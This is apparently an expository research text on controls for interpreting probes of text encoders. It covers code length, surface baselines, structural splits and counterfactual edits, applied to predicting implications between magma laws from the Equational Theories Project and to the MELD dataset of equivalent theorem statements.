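$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_j \mid x_j)$$

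where the blocks end at examples $t_1, \dots, t_S$ (with $t_S = n$) and $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples.

In another invented example, 1,000 equations, each true or false, are split into blocks that end at 10, 100 and 1,000. The first 10 labels take 10 bits. If the probe then gives each correct label a probability of 0.8, the next 90 take 29 bits. If the probability rises to 0.95 after 100 examples, the last 900 take 67 bits, for a total of 106. With a second encoder, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.7, and the total is 563. A probe trained on all 1,000 equations might be equally accurate for both encoders, but the second makes the label much harder to learn.

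Voita and Titov also use a variational version, which charges directly for the probe's weights:

$$L = KL(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\beta}[C(w)]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on before training, and $\beta$ is the distribution that training produces. The first term measures how far apart the two distributions are. $C(w)$ is the number of bits needed to send the labels when the probe has weights $w$, and the second term averages this number over $\beta$. A weight that needn't be precise takes few bits to send. In the paper's experiments, the two versions showed the same trends.

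Measuring code length corrected a misleading result from the control tasks. At ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, a probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But with the online code, the random tags took 302,000 bits to send and the real tags took 173,000. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight cases, but the real tags always had the shorter code.

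In a dataset without repeated equations, coin-toss labels cannot be compressed, so comparing them with the real labels again gives little information about the probe. Code length is still useful for comparing encoders on the real labels. Its main weakness is that any strong regularity can shorten the code, including a shortcut. A probe could learn from a handful of examples to check whether the same number appears on both sides of an equation, and would then need very few bits to send the labels. An encoder that required the probe to learn multiplication would have a longer code.

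### Untrained encoders

A researcher can also replace the encoder's trained weights with random ones, embed the same strings and train the same probe. If the accuracy barely changes, the encoder's training contributed little to it, and most of it comes from the strings, the architecture and the probe.

Probes can score surprisingly well on random networks. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors but randomised the layers above them, and part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. Code length showed the difference more clearly, rising from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. When Li and colleagues randomised the whole of GPT-2, the part-of-speech accuracy of their logistic-regression probe fell from 89.56% to 38.84%, still far above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag. They also tested whether a probe could tell if two phrases refer to the same thing. It scored 81.21%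 with the trained model and 78.33% with the random one. Always giving the more common answer also scores 78.33%, so most of the trained model's score came from the imbalance between yes and no answers.

A large gap between the trained and untrained encoders shows that training made the label easier to extract, but not that the encoder learned algebra. Training on ordinary text may simply make it clearer which digits a string contains, which would help a probe that matches digits. The label also doesn't have to be useful for the model's own task. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where some property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. A probe could still learn to predict that property from the models' vectors.

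### Surface baselines and structural splits

A surface baseline predicts the label without the encoder, using only features that anyone could read off the string, such as its length, its symbols, the number of variables and whether a number appears on both sides. The researcher trains the best predictor she can on these features and tests it on the same examples as the probe. On the digit-matching dataset from the first section, this baseline scores 100%, so the probe's perfect score there is no evidence of algebra.

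Pimentel and colleagues have a general framework that makes the comparison precise. A control function $c$ reduces the vector to some chosen features, and the gain is the information lost in the process:

$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

Let $c$ keep only the surface features. For an algebraic label and an encoder that gives different strings different embeddings, $H(T \mid R)$ is zero, so the gain is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the surface features are known. This depends on the dataset and not on the encoder. It is zero for the digit-matching dataset and 1 bit for a balanced dataset whose surface features don't help predict the label. A researcher can therefore estimate the gain before embedding any equations. If it is close to zero, no probe result on that dataset can support a claim about algebra.

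The cues are surprisingly difficult to remove. The equation 2(x+3) = 2x+6 is true and 3(x+2) = 2x+6 is false, but they contain the same characters, so a predictor that only counts symbols can't separate them. However, only in the true equation do both sides start with the same digit. The false equation 2(x+6) = 2x+3 removes that difference and still uses the same characters, but its last number is smaller than the one in the bracket, which never happens in a true equation of this form if all the numbers are positive and whole. The dataset therefore also needs false equations like 2(x+3) = 2x+8, where both sides start with the same digit and the last number is larger than the one in the bracket.

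The baseline mustn't be too powerful either. Since the string determines the label, a large network trained on raw strings could learn to multiply, and it would be unreasonable to require the probe to beat it. Belinkov calls a model trained directly on the input a *skyline*, an estimate of the best achievable performance. The line between surface features and algebra is partly a matter of judgement, so researchers should list the features they used.

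A structural split tests for memorising, which a surface baseline does not detect. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a(x+b) for every a except 7, then tests it only on expressions where a is 7. Expansions memorised in training don't help the probe on this test. But digit matching works as well when a is 7 as when it is 2, so the split does not detect it. Control tasks give little information when equations don't repeat, so algebraic probing depends mainly on using the baseline and the split together, with the baseline trained and tested on the same split as the probe.

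In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) show how much a surface baseline can change the interpretation of a result. They trained linear probes on three frozen sentence encoders, two of them Qwen3 models, to predict how many propositions (minimal units of meaning) human annotators had found in a Wikipedia sentence. Longer sentences tend to contain more propositions, and the token count alone had a correlation of 0.81 with the human count. That was higher than the probes on the two Qwen3 models (0.77 and 0.79) and close to the probe on the third encoder (0.83).

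Li and colleagues calculated a partial correlation, which removes whatever length explains from both the prediction and the human count before comparing them. It was between 0.40 and 0.49 for the probes and about zero for the token count. They also collected 2,341 pairs of test sentences that had the same number of tokens but different numbers of propositions. The probes ordered 67% to 71% of these pairs correctly, against 50% for chance. Two symbolic counters, one based on parts of speech and the other on verbs, did no better than chance. So the encoders record something about the number of propositions, but much less than a raw correlation of 0.8 suggests. The analogous test in algebra would compare true and false equations with the same length and symbols.

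Li and colleagues also describe a pilot study that they retracted. It used 48 sentences, while the vectors had hundreds or thousands of coordinates. They trained on 47 sentences at a time and predicted the one left out, but they had first whitened the vectors (rescaled them to vary equally in every direction) using all 48. Under these conditions, the prediction for the omitted sentence approached the right answer for purely geometric reasons. In the pilot, a modern encoder seemed to record the number of propositions far better than one from 2021 (partial correlations of 0.58 and 0.14). In the full study, with 5,062 training sentences and a separate test set, the older encoder scored slightly higher than the modern ones.

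Subtracting a baseline can introduce an error of its own, as Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, found when trying to detect whether a language model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. A probe reads the model's internal vectors and tries to separate the suspect questions from reference questions that the model has not seen. Its excess separability at layer $\ell$ is

$$\Delta_\ell = BA_\ell - BA_{\text{nuis}}$$

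where $BA$ is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes. The second term is the score of a similar probe that sees only nuisance features, which include short character sequences, counts such as length and digits, and statistics from an unrelated model. Braun also requires several checks. One repeats the analysis with random labels, where any apparent success means that there is a mistake in the procedure. Another divides the reference questions into two random halves, which the probe should not be able to tell apart.

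Braun then tested a statistic, the largest excess at any layer, on simulated data with no contamination. Its false alarm rate should have been 5%, but it was 3% with 96 nuisance features and 98.8% with 1,200. With 1,200 features, the baseline probe had too few examples to find the right direction, so its accuracy dropped from 65% to 57% and the excess grew. In algebra, a baseline with thousands of character-sequence counts might likewise do worse than one with five well-chosen features, which would make the encoder look better than it is. Researchers should report the strongest baseline they can find, which may not be the one with the most features.

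Braun's improved method compares the shape of the accuracy curve across layers with that of a placebo split within the reference questions. This correction was very noisy on real models. One result had seemed significant at p = 0.0075, but when Braun accounted for the uncertainty in the baseline, p rose to 0.0745.

### Changing irrelevant features

A probe can beat its baselines and still measure a mixture of algebra and something else. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple argument for this. To apply it to equations, let $T$ be 1 if an equation is true and 0 if it is false, and let $N$ be 1 if it has some irrelevant property, such as being long, and 0 otherwise. Compare the scores

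$$s_1 = T \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N, \quad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

Under $s_2$, every true equation scores at least 1 and every false one scores at most $\alpha$. Both scores therefore rank all the true equations above all the false ones, so no test of ranking accuracy can distinguish the two scores. But making an equation longer without changing its truth raises $s_2$ and leaves $s_1$ the same.

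Klein's test edits the input so that only $N$ changes, then divides the average change in the probe's score by the average gap between the two classes of $T$. A result of 0 means the edits cause no net shift, and a result of 1 means they move the score as much as a change of class would. As a placebo, Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which had little effect.

In one experiment, the probes used the vectors of Qwen2.5-7B, a generative language model, to predict whether a restaurant review was positive about the service. Opinions of the food were the irrelevant feature, and in the training data they matched opinions of the service 90% of the time. Among probes with statistically equivalent accuracy, rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 0.54 to 0.83 of the gap.

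Another experiment used product reviews, where people write "I" about equally often in positive and negative reviews. When Klein chose a training sample in which "I" was linked to sentiment, equally accurate probes came to depend on the word, with shifts of 0.11 to 0.22. Balanced training data mostly removed the systematic effect. The same problem could arise in algebra, where a program generates the training examples and may, for instance, make the true equations longer on average.

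Algebra also makes the test easier. Klein used two language models to check that each edit changed only what it was supposed to, and they both accepted just 41% of the restaurant edits. In algebra, the rules guarantee that renaming x as y throughout an equation, swapping its sides or reordering a sum never changes whether it is true, so the probe's score should barely move. Edits can also target a suspected shortcut. Changing 2(x+3) = 2x+3 to 2(x+3) = 2x+5 leaves the equation false but removes the repeated 3, so a digit-matching probe would switch its answer to "true".

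Such tests cover only the features the researcher thinks of. For example, a probe that matches digits would pass every test based on renaming variables or swapping sides. The tests also show only what the probe's score responds to. Finding out whether the model uses that information requires intervening on its internal vectors, as in the later section on two-digit arithmetic.

### Predicting the vector from the features

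Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, predict the vector from a list of features instead of the reverse. They do this partly because ordinary probe accuracies for different labels are not comparable. In the speech model wav2vec2, a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this doesn't show that the speaker's identity has more influence on the vectors. They also do it because features are often correlated. A probe for grammatical categories may be recognising individual words, each of which usually belongs to only one category.

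Their encoding probe is a linear regression from all the features to the vector. Its error is the unexplained variance,

$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

the share of the variation among the vectors that the features fail to predict. Shen and colleagues then remove one set of features, fit the regression again and see how much the error rises. The increase is what that set contributed beyond all the others. They found, for example, that grammatical and word-level features contributed independently.

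For an algebra encoder, the features could be the digits, symbols, length, variable names and the coefficients of the expanded form. If removing the coefficients makes no difference, the surface features explain everything the coefficients could, even if an ordinary probe can decode the coefficients accurately. The encoding probe is also closer to the claim about geometry, because cosine similarity depends on every coordinate of the vectors. A feature that accounts for little of the variation in the vectors would barely affect the encoding probe's result, even if an ordinary probe could decode it well, as one did with the sentiment of film reviews.

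The result depends on how the researcher describes the surface. If she includes a separate indicator for every combination of a and b, the indicators already determine the product, so the expanded form cannot contribute anything, whatever the encoder does. If she includes a and b only as two separate numbers, the expanded form may appear to contribute because a linear regression can't multiply them. But any other quantity that depends on a and b together, such as the larger of the two, might also appear to contribute. Shen and colleagues also stress that their method is observational and cannot establish what role a feature plays in the model's computation.

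### When a probe fails

Belinkov quotes several studies that took a probe's low accuracy as a sign that the property was missing from the vectors. For algebraic labels, that inference is wrong as long as different equations have different vectors, because the vectors must then contain the information. Under the lower bound from Pimentel and colleagues, a good probe proves that the vectors contain at least a certain amount of information about the label. When the probe is bad, the bound is near zero, so the true amount could be anything up to the full 1 bit.

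A probe may fail because of its form, as in a case described in the section on numbers and correct sums, or because of too few training examples or a poor choice of layer or pooling method. According to Braun, a negative result shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the point where the researcher read the vectors. Li and colleagues likewise treat the results of their linear probes for propositions as lower bounds, since a nonlinear probe might have found more.

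A probe's failure is more informative if the same probe, with the same amount of data, succeeds on a comparable label, such as whether two expressions have the same coefficient of x. It is also more informative if accuracy on the original label stays at chance with ten times as much training data. Even then, the failure shows only that this kind of probe cannot easily extract the label. That is enough for some purposes. For example, a search engine that ranks expressions by cosine similarity gets no benefit from information that only a large neural network could extract.

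## Predicting which algebraic laws imply others

Implication between algebraic laws is a good label for trying out these controls because mathematicians have determined whether the first law implies the second for all 22 million pairs from one list. A small neural network trained on some of these answers predicted 99.7% of unseen ones correctly, but a simple rule that never compares the two laws scores 97.7%.

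### Magmas, laws and implication

A magma is a set with one operation, ◇, that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The operation doesn't have to obey any other rules. For example, the integers with subtraction form a magma. A magma with three elements is a 3 × 3 multiplication table filled in with those elements, so there are $3^9$, or 19,683, ways to make one.

An equational law is an equation between two expressions built from variables and ◇. A magma satisfies the law if the equation holds for all values of the variables. The commutative law is x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and the associative law is x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. Addition of integers satisfies both laws, and subtraction satisfies neither.

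One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, x = x ◇ y implies x = x ◇ x, because y can stand for the same element as x. The converse is false, because in a magma where a ◇ b is always b, x ◇ x equals x but x ◇ y equals y. So implication has a direction, unlike the equivalence of 2(x+3) and 2x+6. Two laws are equivalent if each implies the other.

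A single magma that satisfies the first law but not the second is enough to refute an implication. To prove one, a mathematician can use the first law to rewrite one side of the second until it becomes the other side. By Birkhoff's completeness theorem, such a rewriting exists whenever the implication is true. But the rewriting may be very long, and no algorithm can decide every case.

Every law implies x = x, because every magma satisfies x = x. The law x = y implies every law, because only a magma with a single element satisfies it, and such a magma satisfies every law.

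### The Equational Theories Project

In September 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao launched an online project to determine every implication between short laws. There are 4,694 laws with at most four operations, if laws that differ only in variable names or the order of the sides count as one. They form 4,694², or 22,033,636, ordered pairs, including each law paired with itself. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first law implies the second in 8,178,279 of these pairs (37.1%). The project finished in April 2025, after the proof assistant Lean had checked the proofs and refutations.

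Some implications are far harder to settle than others. Participants needed direct proofs for only 10,657 of the true implications, because the rest follow from those by simple logic. They refuted many of the false ones with small multiplication tables. By contrast, the proof that law 1729 does not imply law 817 took several months and over 4,000 lines of Lean code. A predictor's average accuracy over all 22 million pairs therefore gives almost no information about its accuracy on the hard ones.

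### Two networks that predict implication

Bolan and colleagues also trained a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along its input, to predict whether one law implies another. The network has five convolutional layers and reads the two laws character by character. They randomly split the pairs into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing, and the network classified 99.7% of the test pairs correctly. They trained it from scratch on this one task, so it isn't a probe on a frozen encoder, but its accuracy raises the same questions of interpretation.

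The accuracy surprised the researchers, so as a control they gave every pair a random yes or no and retrained the network. It scored 49.99%. No pair of laws appears twice, so the score had to be near 50% unless there was a bug, such as test answers among the inputs. The control could not measure how much the network remembers about individual laws.

Tao suggested a more informative control in *Machine learning, first results*, an online discussion that Brox (2024) started. The researcher keeps the pattern of implications but shuffles which law takes which place in it. The commutative law might then take the place of x = y and "imply" everything. Algebra does not help predict the shuffled labels, but a network can still memorize that a particular string implies everything. If the network did almost as well on the shuffled labels, its original accuracy could have depended little on the content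 of the laws. Bolan and colleagues mention this experiment but had not carried it out when they wrote.

In Brox's thread, Adam Topaz described a model that is closer to an encoder. He first trained a small transformer on about 2 million randomly generated equations to produce a vector for each. He then trained it further on the implication labels so that its 64-coordinate vectors would help predict them. The model was about 97% accurate when he trained on a random 70% of the pairs and tested on the rest.

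Topaz then tried a harder split, training only on pairs in which both laws came from a randomly chosen 75% of the laws. Accuracy was again about 97%, both on pairs with at least one new law and on pairs of two new laws. So the model did not have to see a law in training to make good predictions about it. To interpret these numbers, we need to know how well a predictor can do with very little information.

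### A rule that reads one law

A predictor that always answers "false" is right 62.9% of the time. A much better rule looks only at the first law of each pair and answers "true" if that law is equivalent to x = y, and "false" otherwise. If there are $s$ such laws, the rule answers "true" for $4694s$ pairs. All of those answers are correct, because a law equivalent to x = y implies every law. The rule's only errors are the true implications that start from some other law, so its accuracy is

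$$1 - \frac{8{,}178{,}279 - 4694\,s}{22{,}033{,}636}$$

Bolan and colleagues found that $s$ is 1,496. The rule therefore predicts "true" for 7,022,224 pairs and misses 1,156,055 true implications, for an accuracy of 94.75%. Almost 86% of the true implications in the list start from one of these 1,496 laws.

Many of these laws have a visible cue. Suppose a law has the form x = w, where w is an expression that does not contain x, as in x = y ◇ z. If we change x to some other element and leave y and z alone, the right-hand side stays the same, so any two elements must be equal. The law is therefore equivalent to x = y. Exactly 816 laws in the list have this form:

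$$1 + 2 + 10 + 75 + 728 = 816$$

The terms count the laws in which w has zero, one, two, three and four operations. A program can recognise these laws by checking whether the letter x appears again. If it answers "true" when the first law has this form and "false" otherwise, it is right on 80.3% of all pairs. Unlike the digit-matching shortcut, this cue never produces a false positive, because it rests on a small theorem.

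Recognising the other 680 laws requires algebra. Take x = y ◇ (x ◇ z). If we replace z with p ◇ r, the law becomes

$$x = y \diamond (x \diamond (p \diamond r))$$

Replacing x with p and y with x in the law also gives $x \diamond (p \diamond r) = p$. Substituting this into the line above leaves x = y ◇ p, which has the visible form, so the original law is equivalent to x = y. Swapping the last two letters of the original law gives x = y ◇ (z ◇ x), which contains the same symbols the same number of times but is not equivalent to x = y, since any magma in which a ◇ b is always b satisfies it. Some cases are much harder. Law 1689, x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z), is also equivalent to x = y, but all the known proofs came from computers, though the project's participants rewrote one so that people could follow it.

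We can improve the rule without comparing the two laws. The second-largest group of equivalent laws has 419 members, including the constant law, x ◇ y = z ◇ w, which makes every product the same element. A magma that satisfies any law in this group also satisfies all 1,555 laws on the list that have an operation on both sides, because both sides equal that element.

One rule predicts whether a first law implies a second by adding up points. The first law gets 10 points if it is equivalent to x = y, and 1 point if it is equivalent to the constant law. The second law gets 10 points if it is x = x, and 1 point if it has an operation on both sides. The rule answers "true" if the total is at least 2. It never gives a wrong "true", but it misses 501,312 true implications, so its accuracy is 97.7%.

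| Predictor | Accuracy on all pairs |
|---|---|
| Always "false" | 62.9% |
| "True" if the first law is x = w and w does not contain x | 80.3% |
| "True" if the first law is equivalent to x = y | 94.75% |
| Points for each law, added together | 97.7% |

The total has the same form as the score of a linear probe on two concatenated vectors. In the first section, such a probe could not identify equivalent expressions. It could still reach 97.7% accuracy on implication if these few groups of laws were linearly decodable from the embeddings, so an accuracy of 97% is not evidence that a model compares the two laws.

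Topaz's transformer is about as accurate as the points rule, but this does not show that it uses a similar method. The convolutional network is clearly better at 99.7%, which amounts to about 66,000 errors across all the pairs. However, there was another way to do well on its test.

### How a random split leaks answers

In a random split of pairs, every law appears in both training and test pairs. With 60% of the pairs in training, each law comes first in about 2,800 of them. If all of those pairs are labeled "true", the network only has to memorize that the law implies every other law. It doesn't need to prove that law 1689, for example, is equivalent to x = y, because the people who produced the labels already did that algebra.

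Some labels also follow from others. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, so two training labels can determine a test label. Likewise, if A implies B but not C, then B cannot imply C. In the thread, Vlad Tsyrklevich pointed out that a model can also use these relationships to guess a label without a complete chain. If the laws that A implies in the training data have little in common with the laws that B implies, then A probably doesn't imply B.

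Equivalent laws are another source of leakage. The 4,694 laws fall into 1,415 equivalence classes, and replacing a law with an equivalent one never changes a label. The 22 million pairs therefore contain at most 1,415², or about 2 million, separate questions. If the first law in a test pair is equivalent to x = y, the training set will contain about 900 pairs with the same second law and a first law that is also equivalent to x = y.

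Each law also has a mirror image, which we get by swapping the operands of every ◇. The mirror image of x = x ◇ y is x = y ◇ x. If a magma satisfies a law, the magma with the reversed operation satisfies the law's mirror image, so A implies B exactly when A's mirror image implies B's. Training uses 60% of the pairs, so about 60% of the test pairs that differ from their mirror image have that mirror image in the training set.

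Bolan and colleagues considered whether the network had learned only that implications chain together. They noted that about 600,000 explicit implications, or 2.7% of the pairs, generated all the rest. They argued that a network relying only on chaining should do much worse when trained on fewer pairs than that. The network still scored 99.3% when trained on a random 1% of the pairs and 98.9% when trained on 0.5%, so they concluded that chaining is probably not enough to explain its accuracy.

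This is a reasonable argument about chaining, but it doesn't rule out memory. With 1% of the pairs, each law still comes first in about 47 training pairs and second in another 47, which is enough to estimate how often it implies other laws and how often they imply it. With 0.1%, each law comes first only about five times, and accuracy fell to 92.2%, below the rule that reads one law. (That rule has an unfair advantage, since it starts with a complete list of the laws equivalent to x = y.)

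### Keeping whole families out of training

Topaz's split by laws prevents the model from remembering a test law, but related laws can still be in the training set. If 75% of the laws are used for training, they will include about 1,120 of the 1,496 laws equivalent to x = y, and the mirror images of about three quarters of the held-out laws. A model could do well on a held-out law because it looks like an equivalent one seen in training.

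In a stricter split, the researcher puts each law in a block with all the laws equivalent to it or to its mirror image, then assigns each whole block to training or testing. Training pairs contain only laws from training blocks, and test pairs contain only laws from test blocks. Pairs with one law from each are best left out or scored separately, because a model may have learned in training that one of the two laws implies almost every other law.

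No combination of training labels can then determine a test label. Chaining two implications gives a conclusion only about laws that appear in them, and every law in the training pairs comes from a training block. Replacing a law with an equivalent one or with its mirror image gives another law in the same block. To infer a test label from the training labels, a model needs some information about the content of the laws.

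The largest block, which contains the 1,496 laws equivalent to x = y, needs special treatment because a random assignment could put almost a third of the list on either side of the split. If the researcher sets that block aside, 3,198 laws remain. They form 10,227,204 pairs, of which only 11.3% are true implications, so a predictor that always answers "false" is right 88.7% of the time. She should therefore test on equal numbers of true and false pairs. Setting aside the 419 laws equivalent to the constant law also makes sense, because they account for more than half of the remaining true implications.

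The split doesn't prevent the network from using surface features that work equally well on new laws. Tao suspected that the network was largely relying on the number of variables, since a law with few variables does not usually imply one with more. Each true implication in the test set therefore needs to be matched with a false one whose laws have the same numbers of variables and operations.

Another possible test uses longer laws, such as the 57,882 with five operations. Bolan and colleagues suggest that their network might help predict implications among these laws. The test would show whether a model can handle longer expressions. It would still need the block structure, because a law with five operations can be equivalent to a shorter one.

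### Vectors from random multiplication tables

A vector for a law doesn't have to come from a text encoder. Berlioz and Melliès (2026), in *The latent space of equational theories*, computed vectors from how the laws behave. They typically generated 1,000 random magmas of a fixed size $N$ between 4 and 16. For each law with $k$ variables and each magma $A$, they calculated

$$p = \frac{\text{number of assignments for which the law holds in } A}{N^k}$$

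The 1,000 fractions form the law's vector. In a magma with 8 elements, the fraction is 1 for x = x and 1/8 for x = y. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, then reduces each vector to three coordinates.

This calculation uses no implication labels, yet equivalent laws ended up close together, at an average distance of 0.69. The average was 7.17 between laws where only one implies the other, and 5.29 when no other law in the list came between the two. This looks like good evidence for the geometry claim, at least for vectors computed from behaviour.

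However, the average mostly describes a single class, because about 90% of the equivalent pairs lie among the 1,496 laws equivalent to x = y. Of these laws, 816 have the visible cue, meaning that they have the form x = w and x does not appear in w. For each choice of the other variables, exactly one value of x then makes x = w true. The fraction is therefore $1/N$ in every magma, so all 816 laws have identical vectors. Pairs of these laws account for 27% of all equivalent pairs, which explains why at least a quarter of the distances that Berlioz and Melliès report for equivalent laws are zero.

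They also found, to their surprise, that the laws cluster by the number of operations on each side. A likely reason is that a random magma almost never satisfies a substantial law. For example, a random magma with 8 elements is commutative with probability $8^{-28}$. The vectors therefore record how often each law holds by coincidence, which depends heavily on how the law is written. A fairer test of geometry would compare equivalent laws with non-equivalent laws that have the same numbers of operations and variables.

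Finite magmas also have a limit in principle. Two of the laws that the project studied have nicknames:

$$\text{Asterix:}\quad x = y \diamond (x \diamond (y \diamond x))$$
$$\text{Obelix:}\quad x = (y \diamond x) \diamond (y \diamond (y \diamond x))$$

Every finite magma that satisfies the Asterix law also satisfies the Obelix law, but an infinite magma can satisfy the first without the second. Asterix therefore does not imply Obelix, even though no sample of finite magmas can contain a counterexample. The two laws can still have different vectors, because the fractions measure partial agreement. Implications that fail only on infinite magmas make up at most 822 of the 22 million pairs, so they barely affect average accuracy.

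### Language models with a cheat sheet

In March 2026, Tao and the mathematician Damek Davis launched a contest to see how much of the project's knowledge would fit into a short text. Participants wrote a cheat sheet of at most 10 kilobytes, which small language models read before judging whether one law implies another. *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), the announcement on Tao's blog What's new, reports that cheap models were about 50% accurate without help and 55–60% accurate with a suitable cheat sheet. Frontier models could already solve many of the problems, but at greater expense, so the low scores reflect the choice of models.

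The standard practice set contains 500 true and 500 false implications. If the true ones are a random sample of all true implications, the rule that uses only the first law would score about 93%, because it gets all the false ones and 86% of the true ones right. The organisers also selected harder problems to make the more obvious strategies less effective.

In *Less Is More*, Cázares (2026) tested more than 40 cheat sheets, mainly with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On 400 hard problems, the model scored 59.75% without a cheat sheet and 79.25% with the best one. In the contest's official evaluation, the same cheat sheet scored 55.5%, slightly below the official score without one. Cázares attributes the drop to a different distribution of problems, though the two evaluations also used different hosting services and output limits.

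The first step in that cheat sheet may have contributed. Cázares describes it as treating the first law in an implication as equivalent to x = y if some variable appears exactly once on one side. The law x = x ◇ y meets this condition, but magmas of any size satisfy it if a ◇ b is always a. The Asterix and Obelix laws disprove Cázares's further claim that every false implication has a small finite counterexample.

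Other entries show how much the selection of problems matters. One cheat sheet scored 99.0% on a set of 200 hard problems and 56.3% on the set of 400. Its name, "98_hard200", suggests that its author wrote it for the set of 200. Another applied a fixed decision tree to five features of the first law, such as its number of variables and how deeply its operations are nested, and ignored the second law. It scored 80.0% on the set of 200, where half the implications are true, and 59.0% on the set of 400, about the same as GPT-OSS with no cheat sheet in Cázares's own test.

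*Birkhoff in 8.7 KB* (Saha, 2026) took a more mathematical approach. Its cheat sheet lists nine magmas and explains how to tell from the written form of a law whether each magma satisfies it. For instance, a magma in which a ◇ b always equals a satisfies a law exactly when both sides start with the same variable. It satisfies the associative law, whose sides both start with x, but not the commutative law, whose sides start with x and y. So associativity does not imply commutativity, and the model can determine this by comparing the first letters of the two sides of each law.

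Conversely, commutativity does not imply associativity. One counterexample uses the remainders 0, 1 and 2 after division by 3, with a ◇ b = −a − b. This operation is commutative, but it is not associative, because 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) is 1 and (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 is 2. Saha's version of this check uses only how deeply each variable is nested in the brackets.

The model should answer "false" if any of the nine magmas satisfies the first law but not the second, and "true" otherwise. Every "false" is correct if the model follows the procedure accurately, but some "true" answers will be wrong. These checks are hard to classify as either surface features or algebra, because each uses only the written string but is justified by a proof.

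Saha's cheat sheet finished 85th out of 1,061 participants, with a modest average accuracy of 57.7% across three models and three levels of difficulty. With GPT-OSS, it scored 77.8% on normal problems and 49.7% on the hardest. Saha attributes many errors to models misreading the structure of an expression, such as its leftmost variable or the depth of its brackets. A short program could carry out all nine checks perfectly, so the scores partly measure how reliably a language model follows instructions.

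In the second stage of the contest, a correct guess, such as one based on the number of variables, no longer earns credit. According to the rules in the SAIR Foundation's *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* repository, participants submit a program that can call a language model, and each answer needs a certificate that Lean can check. The certificate is a proof if the answer is "true" and a counterexample magma if it is "false". Even so, a demonstration program that searches through small magmas solves about 40–50% of the standard practice problems without using a language model. The repository contains rules and practice problems but no contest scores.

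### The missing experiment with a frozen encoder

No published study appears to have trained a probe on a frozen, general-purpose text encoder to predict these implications. Brox and his collaborator considered methods from language processing but expected a network pretrained on natural language to do badly. Topaz trained his model's vectors on the implication labels, so it is not a substitute for such a study. The experiment would take little compute, since the encoder only has to embed 4,694 short strings.

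The researcher should embed each law separately and train two probes on the same pairs. The first is a linear probe on the two vectors joined end to end, which can learn only which laws tend to imply others and which laws others tend to imply. The second adds a bilinear term, like the probe that Wu and colleagues used on logical formulas, so that it can also relate the two laws:

$$\text{score}(u,v) = w_1 \cdot u + w_2 \cdot v + u^\top W v + b$$

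Here $u$ is the embedding of the first law and $v$ is the embedding of the second. $W$ should not be symmetric, since the order of the laws matters. If the second probe does no better than the first, the experiment provides no evidence that the embeddings help to compare the laws.

With 1,024 coordinates, $W$ has over a million weights, which is a lot to fit to a few thousand laws. Reducing the embeddings to 50 coordinates would cut this to 2,500. The researcher should compute the reduction from the training laws alone, to avoid the kind of error that led Li and colleagues to retract their pilot study.

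She should split the laws by blocks and set aside the two largest classes. For each true test pair, she could then choose a false pair that has the same numbers of variables and operations and that Saha's nine magmas fail to refute. The nine-magma procedure labels all of these pairs "true", so it scores exactly 50%. A probe of the second form, trained on surface features instead of embeddings, would show whether any simple cues remain. The features should include how often each variable appears, the first and last variable on each side, and the depth of the brackets.

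Comparing the trained encoder with one that has random weights would show how much the training contributes. Tao's shuffled labels are also useful, mainly when the pairs are split at random, where they measure how well the probe can memorize individual laws. With the block split, nothing the probe learns from shuffled training laws carries over to shuffled test laws, so a score well above 50% on balanced test pairs would suggest a mistake in the procedure.

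The researcher can also test edits that leave the answer unchanged, such as renaming variables, swapping the sides of an equation, or replacing both laws with their mirror images. Topaz renamed variables and swapped sides at random during training, which encourages a model to ignore these differences. A frozen encoder has had no such training, so its vectors may change considerably when x is renamed y.

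If the second probe scored 70% on the matched pairs while the first probe and the surface baseline stayed near 50%, that would be evidence that some information about implication is easy to extract from the embeddings, and that it transfers to families of laws outside the training data. A score of 50% from the second probe would be more informative if the same probe succeeded on an easier label for a pair, such as whether one law is the mirror image of the other, with similar-looking pairs as the false cases.

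## Finding the same theorem stated in different words

Researchers can test the geometry claim without training a probe. They embed a collection of statements, rank them by cosine similarity, and check whether equivalent statements are each other's nearest neighbours. An encoder that passed would be useful to mathematicians, because the same result often appears in several fields in different vocabulary. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (Alexander, Leonen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of over 14,000 withdrawn preprints, 2.5% of which were withdrawn because their results had already appeared elsewhere.

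### The MELD pairs

For this test, Ye and colleagues built MELD (Mathematically Equivalent but Lexically Different Pairs), a dataset of 270 pairs of statements in English and LaTeX. The statements come from nine pairs of subfields that describe many of the same ideas, such as vector spaces and module theory, measure theory and probability theory, or graph theory and linear algebra.

For each pair of subfields, the researchers described the connection to Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, and asked it for 30 pairs of statements. They reviewed the pairs by hand and edited them to make the wording less similar. They then had GPT-5.5, a language model from OpenAI, check whether the statements were valid and equivalent, and whether they could be made to sound even less alike.

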